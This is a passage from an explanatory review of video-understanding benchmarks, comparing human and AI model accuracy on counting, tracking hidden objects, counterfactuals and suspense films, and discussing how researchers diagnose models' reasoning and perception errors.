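Much of the rest may come from the limited input. Most models got 128 frames and a transcript. At the median video length of 47 minutes, that is one frame every 22 seconds. The median piece of evidence lasts about 17 seconds, so it appears in at least one frame 77% of the time, and three such pieces all appear only 46% of the time. As Tsuchiya and colleagues point out, this setup doesn't measure the best that models with long video input could do. Adding frames helped Gemini 2.5 Flash at first, but its accuracy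 eventually fell as more were added.

Widely spaced frames also make it hard to tell one long appearance from two short ones. EC-Bench counts an object that returns within five seconds as a single appearance. If a logo disappears at 10:04 and returns at 10:08, the count is one, but if it returns at 10:12, the count is two. If a model gets frames from 10:00 and 10:22 but none in between, the logo is in both, and the frames don't show when it returned or whether it ever left the screen.

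Accuracy is highest when the evidence is in a few places in the video and falls sharply when it is in many. Some errors are far too large to come from a single mistake. When asked how many times a video showed AI-generated content, GPT-4o answered 5, but the correct answer was 26.

Tsuchiya and colleagues argue that models count badly because they fail to find the right things to count. Models that made better lists of instances also tended to count better, with a rank correlation of 0.69 across 22 models. That is weak evidence, since stronger models tend to be better at most tasks. In a more direct test, the team told four models to list every instance before counting. All four improved, but only by 0.5 to 3 points, as one would expect if their lists missed half the instances.

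### Keeping track of what is hidden

*VideoReasonBench* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) describes its benchmark as a test of complex reasoning about what is visible. The benchmark is built around the ability to remember where something was and update its position after every move, as a person must when following the ball in a shell game. In one type of video, numbered tiles on a board are visible at first and then covered while they slide around. The 240 videos last 54 seconds on average and contain between 5 and 14 moves.

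The questions have three levels of difficulty, each testing two skills. The first level is about recalling the moves, the second about working out the hidden arrangement, and the third about what further moves would do. People and models answer in their own words. A language model marks most of the answers, and a program checks proposed moves by carrying them out.

| | People (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Gap (points) |
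|---|---|---|---|
| Recall the order of moves | 87.5 | 69.2 | 18.3 |
| Recall the number of moves | 90.0 | 70.4 | 19.6 |
| Infer a hidden arrangement | 80.0 | 63.3 | 16.7 |
| Compare two arrangements | 75.0 | 56.7 | 18.3 |
| Predict an arrangement | 67.5 | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| Predict the moves needed | 42.5 | 34.6 | 7.9 |
| All questions | 73.8 | 56.0 | 17.8 |

Three of the paper's authors provided the human answers, 40 for each skill, and took almost four minutes per question. They knew the test well, so their scores may be higher than other people's would be. With so few answers, the human score for a single skill has a margin of error of 9 to 15 points. The overall gap is clear, but the apparent differences in its size between skills could be due to chance.

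When the team replaced the videos with written summaries of their key information, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 27.4% to 72.2%, about level with people who had watched the videos. This is strong evidence that the model's main difficulty was seeing the moves, since it could do most of the reasoning once it had them in words. But reasoning still mattered. A larger thinking budget raised the same model's score by about 9 points, compared with less than 2.5 points on each of four other video tests.

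Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by only about 4 points, from 58.2% on videos with 5 to 9 moves to 53.9% on those with 10 to 14. That is a smaller drop than we would expect if the errors came from small slips accumulating. For example, a model that followed each move correctly 95% of the time would get through 7 moves without a mistake 70% of the time, and through 12 moves 54% of the time.

The timing of the reveal made a much bigger difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.9% when the video showed the arrangement at the start and 45.1% when it showed it only at the end, which meant the model had to work backwards through the moves. People may also find working backwards harder, but there are no separate human scores for the two cases.

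### Order, prediction and false memories

Chakraborty and colleagues, whose test replaced text options with frames, also tried two other tasks. Ten people answered a subset of the questions.

| Accuracy (%) | Chance | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the frames before or after an action | 25 | 44 | 30.0 | 33.5 (Kimi K2.6) |
| Choose what happens next to a tower of blocks | 25 | 80 | 69.6 | 69.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
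| Say whether a frame was in the video | 50 | 80 | 58.0 | 60.0 (Qwen2.5-VL) |

The team included the human scores only to show that the tasks are possible, and says it makes no claim about how people compare with models. It doesn't report how many questions the people answered, so the margins of error are unknown. Still, the human score of 44% on finding the right frames suggests that this task is hard for almost anyone. Both scores on it are near the bottom of the scale, so the 14-point gap doesn't mean that the model is close to human ability.

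Questions about what came before an action were again harder than questions about what came after. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.0% on the former and 34.6% on the latter, and Qwen2.5-VL showed a similar difference.

In the prediction task, a model sees the first eight frames of a simulated tower of blocks and chooses among four sets of later frames. Replacing those sets with written captions lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 69.6% to 45.1%, because the captions left out details that distinguish the sets. Whether text helps therefore depends on whether it contains the information needed, as VideoReasonBench's summaries did.

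The third task comes from a psychology experiment. If a film shows someone about to kick a ball and then the ball in flight, people often remember seeing the kick even when the film left it out. Chakraborty and colleagues made similar clips from 20 videos, showed models the moment of contact and asked whether it had been in the clip.

Gemini 2.5 Pro said yes for 83% of the frames that had been there, but also for 67% of those that hadn't. Qwen2.5-VL said yes for 57% and 37%. A standard measure of the ability to tell the two kinds apart is

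d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Both models get 0.51, so they were equally good at telling them apart, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was simply readier to say yes. With only 60 clips, neither model's accuracy is clearly better than a coin toss. The results also don't establish that models share the human illusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed only part of the expected pattern, and Qwen2.5-VL didn't show it at all.

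### Counterfactual questions

A model can get a "what if" question wrong because it misjudged what happened in the video, even if it reasoned correctly about the hypothetical change. One MINERVA question asks how long kneading dough would have taken at twice the speed. The right answer is 45 seconds, about half of the actual 89. A model that measured the kneading as 60 seconds and correctly halved it would choose 30 seconds, one of the decoys. A model that measured 89 seconds but doubled it would choose another decoy, almost three minutes. Counting how often models choose each decoy would help separate the two kinds of mistake.

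MINERVA's 32.7-point gap on counterfactuals can't show how much of the difficulty lies in imagining a different situation, and neither can the drop in VideoReasonBench scores when people and models have to predict further moves. COVER, a 2025 benchmark by Zhou, Gong and colleagues, was an early attempt to examine this. It added sub-questions to counterfactual questions about videos to check whether a model could identify the facts it had to reason from. Newer models have since replaced those of its time, but the method is still useful.

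### Three levels of difficulty

*Video-MME-v2* groups its tasks into levels instead of tagging each question with several skills. Level 1 covers recognition, simple counting and matching sound with pictures. Level 2 covers actions, order and change over time. Level 3 covers plots, social behaviour, the physical world and learning from a video.

| Group score | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
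| People | 94.8 | 91.1 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with sound | 64.0 | 50.0 | 40.6 |
| Gap (points) | 30.8 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, without sound | 43.2 | 45.4 | 30.2 |

These are group scores, which exaggerate the gap. Under the squared rule, and assuming independent answers, the model's scores correspond to accuracies of about 77%, 67% and 59%, and the human scores to 97%, 95% and 93%. The gap would then be about 20, 28 and 34 points, so it still widens from level to level. These accuracies are approximate because coherence groups use a stricter rule, but their averages across the three levels are within about 2 points of the published accuracies.

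Some models score higher on one level than on the level below it, although the Video-MME Team writes that all models do worse at each successive level. Without sound, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 both score higher on level 2 than on level 1 (32.8 to 30.5 for Kimi K2.5), probably because level 1 depends more on sound. Qwen3.5-27B with thinking and 512 frames scores higher on level 2 even with subtitles (36.4 to 34.4). Some weaker models score higher on level 3 than on level 2.

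The team also argues that mistakes on level 1 carry over to level 2 and from there to level 3. This is plausible, since a model that can't recognize the characters may not be able to explain the plot. But the scores can't establish that a particular failure of recognition caused a later failure of reasoning, because each video has only one group of four questions and the scores for different levels come from different videos. The same pattern would appear if the questions got harder at each level, and people's scores fall too.

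A better test would ask questions from all three levels about the same video. The team's explanation would be much more convincing if a model's level 3 mistakes were concentrated in videos where it had also failed on level 1, and if giving it the correct level 1 answers fixed many of those mistakes.

### Abilities on Video-Index

On Video-Index, the comparison depends heavily on whether the model can use tools. Song and colleagues report accuracy for four groups of abilities:

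| Accuracy (%) | Perception | Time | Space and physics | Reasoning and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteers | 56.0 | 68.0 | 56.0 | 40.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, fixed input | 62.4 | 56.2 | 46.7 | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 5, with tools | 68.4 | 77.2 | 69.1 | 67.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with tools | 68.4 | 77.7 | 71.1 | 68.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with tools | 75.4 | 83.7 | 80.4 | 77.1 |

With fixed input, Claude Opus 5 is 12 points behind the volunteers on questions about time and 9 behind on space and physics, but 6 ahead on perception and 22 ahead on reasoning and knowledge. These differences offset each other, so the model nearly ties with people overall. Its lead on reasoning and knowledge may come largely from what it already knows, since the volunteers scored only 40% on those questions.

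Tools raise Claude Opus 5's scores by 21 points on time and 22 on space and physics, the two skills where it was behind people, but by only 6 on each of the other two. This fits the idea that the model can recover much of what a fixed set of frames leaves out by looking again at the right moment or zooming in on it. These gains are approximate because the runs with and without tools seem to cover slightly different questions.

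GPT-6 Astra with tools outscores the volunteers in every group, by 16 points on time, 19 on perception, 24 on space and physics, and 37 on reasoning and knowledge. However, the human scores probably come from only 25 or 50 questions per group. The margin of error for each difference is about 20 points with 25 questions and about 15 with 50. The leads on space and physics and on reasoning and knowledge exceed both margins. The leads on time and perception could be due to chance if there were only 25 questions. Claude Opus 5's deficits with fixed input could be due to chance in either case.

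The selection of questions also limits comparisons between groups of questions. People's higher score on questions about time might mean that they are especially good at following events, or just that those questions are easier for them.

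## Finding out why a model answered wrongly

A skill tag doesn't show which step of an answer went wrong. A model that gives the wrong number of passes in the basketball question about Pampanga may have watched the wrong play, missed a hand-off, or followed every pass and miscounted. Researchers tell these mistakes apart by reading the explanation the model writes before it chooses an option.

### Four criteria for an explanation

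Nagrani and colleagues read explanations from several models and found four general kinds of mistake. They turned these into criteria, each with a score of 0 if the explanation doesn't meet it, 1 if it partly does and 2 if it fully does. The example under each criterion is a real error by Qwen2.5-VL:

- Perception means identifying objects, actions, speech and on-screen text correctly. One question is about the significance of a basketball player's last shot. Her team was losing 62–60, so the shot would have tied the game. The model gave the score as 60–60 and concluded that the shot would have put her team ahead.
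- Temporal localization means finding the right moments and stating their times. In the question about the wrestling show, the announcer names the winner's reward at 02:15 and the crowd boos. The model placed the announcement at about 03:04 and answered that the wrestlers begin to fight.
- Logic means drawing a sound conclusion from the evidence, even if the evidence itself is wrong. When asked the name of a man sitting in a cage, the model answered "Ryan" because another character says that name. The man responds to "Jacob".
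- Completeness means including every necessary step. When asked to add the six numbers around two settlements in a board game, the model wrote only that the total was 49. The right total is 47, and the explanation gives no clue to whether the model misread a number or added wrongly.

The categories overlap. Qwen2.5-VL took its score of 60–60 from the screen at 1:23, but the player's last shot came at 1:47. If the score was 60–60 at 1:23, the model read it correctly but at the wrong moment, so the mistake belongs under localization.

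### What people found in 400 explanations

Nagrani and colleagues drew 200 questions at random and collected two explanations for each from among Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL. People graded the explanations against the question writers' reasoning traces, so they didn't have to watch every video. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.44 for temporal localization, 0.63 for perception, 0.73 for completeness and 0.77 for logic. With 400 explanations, each average could be off by about 0.05 at most by chance, so localization is clearly the weakest and perception the second weakest, but completeness and logic may be equal.

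These grades can't explain the 26-point gap between people and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because neither that model nor GPT-4.1 was in the sample.

The localization score also depends on whether the model states any times. In one worked example for graders, the explanation is a single sentence repeating the right answer, that the entire audience must close their eyes. It gets full marks for perception and logic, but zero for localization and completeness. A model that had found the right moment but hadn't mentioned it would also get zero for localization, so the 0.44 partly measures how models write their explanations.

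### Grading by a language model

Reading hundreds of explanations is slow, so Nagrani and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Pro grade the same 400 explanations, once without the reference trace and once with it. They measured agreement as the correlation between Gemini's grades and people's grades, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

| | People's average | Average without reference | Agreement | Average with reference | Agreement |
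|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal localization | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Perception | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Logic | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Completeness | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.24 |

Without the reference, the grader scored localization far too high, presumably because a precise but false time looks as convincing as a true one. With the reference, its average score almost matched people's. Some of the improvement may have come from worked examples, which the grader received only when it had the reference.

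The reference made the grader too strict on perception. It may have marked down true details that the reference trace happened not to mention.

The grader's scores for logic account for only about 3% of the variation in people's scores (0.17²), so they are weak evidence. Nagrani and colleagues point out that a reference is of limited use here, since an explanation can be logical and still differ completely from the question writer's. People also gave most explanations high marks for logic, which leaves less variation for a grader to match.

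### Equal accuracy, different explanations

The team then used the version with the reference to grade eight models on the whole test:

| | Accuracy (%) | Perception | Localization | Logic | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.3 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 35.1 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| InternVideo2.5 | 35.2 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 35.9 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
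| o1 | 43.5 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 45.5 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.3 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.5 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

InternVideo2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL are equally accurate, but Qwen2.5-VL scores 0.39 on localization and InternVideo2.5 scores 0.16. Much of this difference probably comes from the length of their explanations. For the question about the goalkeepers' saves, InternVideo2.5's entire explanation was that counting the shots would give the answer. Across the eight models, localization and completeness scores have a correlation of 0.92, which is consistent with short explanations losing marks on both.

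InternVideo2.5 also gives wrong times. It named a poker player's cards correctly but placed them at 20 to 25 seconds into a video instead of at 4:30.

The perception scores correlate more strongly with accuracy than the localization scores do (0.90 compared with 0.72), but eight models are too few to settle which ability matters more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a higher localization score than o1 but the lowest accuracy in the table, so a high localization score evidently doesn't guarantee right answers.

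Instructions also affect explanation scores. When Nagrani and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash the four criteria in advance, its overall explanation score rose from 0.65 to 0.75, but its accuracy rose by only 2 points.

### Right answers with false reasoning

A model can also reach the right answer through reasoning that makes no sense. In the question about the electrician's connector, the nine visible numbers add up to 348.34. One model wrote that the transcript mentioned the connector but not the numbers on it. It guessed that such connectors usually carry "221", "2" and perhaps "1", and added the individual digits to get 8. It then chose 348.34 as the closest option and got full credit for accuracy.

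In another example, the question is which colours the aliens speak in, and the correct answer is green and red. The model wrote that the video was entirely about Scrabble and contained no aliens. It then chose the right option, mistakenly treating it as one that rejected the question.

A third question asks how many cars pass outside the first time a man speaks. He speaks from 00:05 to 00:48. The model started at 07:15 but still reported seeing 11 cars, the correct number.

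Guessing makes such cases common in weak models. If Qwen2.5-VL guesses at random among five options whenever it can't work out the answer, its 35.1% score on MINERVA means that it worked out about 19% of the questions and guessed another 16% correctly. Almost half of its right answers would then be lucky guesses, compared with about one in eight for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A model's explanation also may not show how it reached its answer. The model with the connector may have picked up something from the images that isn't in its explanation.

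### Suspense films and reasoning errors

Another test suggests that reasoning is the main problem. Cheng, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Video-Holmes*, wrote 1,837 six-option questions about 270 suspense films of one to five minutes. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 45.0% without sound. The team then assigned each wrong answer to a single main cause:

| Share of wrong answers (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
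|---|---|---|---|
| Misread something in the film | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Missed important visual evidence | 22 | 24 | 44 |
| Reasoned wrongly from the evidence | 75 | 73 | 54 |
| Reasoned correctly but chose the wrong option | under 1 | 1 | 1 |

The error counts for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking are identical, so one set is almost certainly a copying mistake. GPT-4o's figures are similar, so the general result doesn't depend on the mistaken set.

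The choice of films and questions explains part of the contrast with MINERVA. A three-minute film has less to search through. Many of the questions are about motives, hidden meanings or the film's theme, whereas MINERVA's guidelines exclude matters of opinion. Thinking also helps far more on these questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 30.6% and its thinking version 43.1%, a gain of 12.5 points. On MINERVA, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained between 1.6 and 3.7 points from thinking.

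The diagnosis also depends on how the error types are defined. Cheng and colleagues have no category for looking at the wrong moment, so that mistake has to count as missed evidence or bad reasoning. They also count it as a reasoning error when a model misreads what a piece of visual evidence implies. In one of the films, a clown mimes a pistol with her hand and shatters a real bottle with it, and later she kills two men. If a model answers that she had hidden a gun, it may have missed the bottle, or it may have seen the bottle break and not connected that to the killings. A grader can't tell which if the model's explanation doesn't mention the bottle.

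DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the questions, assigned the causes of the wrong answers from people's notes on the films, without the videos. On MINERVA, a language model agreed poorly with people about logic, which is a reason for caution here, although the grader and the task were different.

Another sign that DeepSeek-R1 was too lenient comes from a small version of Qwen2.5-VL, which answered 27.8% of the questions correctly. DeepSeek-R1 judged that only 13% of those correct answers came from wrong reasoning. For that to be true, wrong reasoning would have to lead to the right option only about one time in twenty, while random guessing would do so one time in six. Tempting decoys could explain some of that difference, but probably not all of it.

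### What happens when a model gets the facts in words

Cheng and colleagues also ran an experiment that points away from reasoning as the main problem. They gave two text-only reasoning setups written material about the films instead of the videos:

| Accuracy (%) | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Captions of single frames, by Qwen2.5-VL | 31.2 | 25.4 |
| Description of the whole film, by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.6 | 61.3 |
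| People's notes on the plot and key clues | 92.0 | 89.7 |

The notes left out the conclusions a viewer was supposed to draw. Both models still answered about 90% of the questions correctly, so they could do most of the reasoning once they had the right facts.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 45.0% when it answered from the video, or 51.3% with sound, but the other two models scored above 60% using only Gemini's description. The description apparently included evidence that Gemini didn't use in its own answers, which supports the diagnosis of poor reasoning. But the two models scored another 27 or 28 points higher when people's notes replaced the description. By this measure, a better account of the film would fix about half of Gemini's errors, far more than the 25% labeled as misread or missed evidence.

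The experiment probably overstates the value of better perception, because the notes already include part of the reasoning, namely which clues matter and how they connect. The questions also came from these notes. The wording of the options may also help the model answer. In the audit by Song and colleagues, a reader without the video answered 54% of a sample of these questions correctly.

### Errors on many benchmarks

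Song and colleagues classified errors on a much larger scale, using 18 categories. For each error, they gave Claude Opus 5 the 32 frames the model had seen, the question, the right answer, and the model's wrong answer with its explanation. A category counted only if two independent judgements agreed on it. Among the 76 benchmarks with at least 20 classified errors, the most common problem was recognising fine-grained actions on 27 and spatial relations on 13. The order of events was the most common problem on 7, and counting actions on another 7.

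That ranking seems to leave out the largest category, "language prior", which means answering from what is usually true instead of from the video. Claude Opus 5 seems to have done this when it chose the usual order of events for the reversed butterfly video. Language priors account for 49% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's classified errors and 60% of Claude Opus 5's, though the team examined the two models on different benchmarks. Fine-grained action accounts for 9% and 13%. When language priors are included, action is the largest category on only four benchmarks in the detailed results.

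Temporal localization, the weakest point on MINERVA, accounts for just 2% or 3% of these errors. The benchmarks include many short clips, and the judges looked for the cause of a wrong answer rather than for times missing from an explanation.

Song and colleagues count language priors, where a model answers from what usually happens, as errors of reasoning and knowledge. That group covers about 75% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's errors on *Video-MME-v2*, but only 8% are failures to combine several steps, and the rest are language priors. A model may rely on what usually happens because it couldn't see what happened in the video. Counting language priors as perception errors instead would reverse the conclusion about what models find hard.

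A simple check is to ask the model the same question without the video. If it chooses the same wrong option, a language prior is a likely cause. If it chooses a different option, something in the images probably caused the error.

Song and colleagues attribute 48% of the classified errors on Video-Holmes to multi-step reasoning, which seems to support Cheng and colleagues. But these errors came from runs in which the list of options contained only letters, without the answers, so they are very weak evidence.

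### Do early mistakes spread?

The claim in *Video-MME-v2* that mistakes in perception spread to the understanding of time, and from there to complex reasoning, predicts that better input should help at every level. Adding frames gives a rough test. With thinking and subtitles, going from 64 to 512 frames changed the group scores of Qwen3.5-397B as follows:

| | 64 frames | 512 frames | Approximate gain in accuracy (points) |
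|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, recognition and counting | 34.8 | 50.3 | 13 |
| Level 2, actions and time | 30.4 | 41.8 | 11 |
| Level 3, complex reasoning | 28.4 | 30.7 | 2 |

The last column uses the squared rule and assumes independent answers. The small gain on level 3 counts against the idea that missing frames are what holds complex reasoning back. It doesn't rule out other failures of perception, because these questions may depend on things that extra frames don't show, such as tone of voice. By the same conversion, adding sound raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on level 3 by about 10 points.

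### Giving the model the missing step

A more direct test would correct one step at a time and measure the gain. MINERVA is well suited to this because 99.6% of its reference traces contain times. A tester could first cut the video down to the moments in the trace, and then replace those clips with a correct written description that leaves out the conclusion. People would have to take the same tests, since they may improve too. With invented numbers, the results might be:

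| Accuracy (%) | People | Model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole video | 92 | 60 | 32 |
| Only the relevant clips | 94 | 68 | 26 |
| Correct description of the clips | 95 | 86 | 9 |

Here, finding the right moments would account for 6 points of the gap, seeing what happens in them for 17, and reasoning for the remaining 9.

Some studies have given models a correct description of the video. In VideoReasonBench, written summaries more than doubled Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy. In a 2026 sports test by Chen and colleagues, annotations helped Qwen3-VL-30B much more with recognizing actions than with the referee's decision. These results suggest that perception is often the larger obstacle, and that its share of the errors depends heavily on the question.

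A description can give away the answer, so a tester should check how often a model picks the right option from the description without the question. If the model gets the clip before the description, the gain from the clip underestimates how often it looked at the wrong moment, because a model that both looks at the wrong moment and can't recognize the action improves only when it gets the description.
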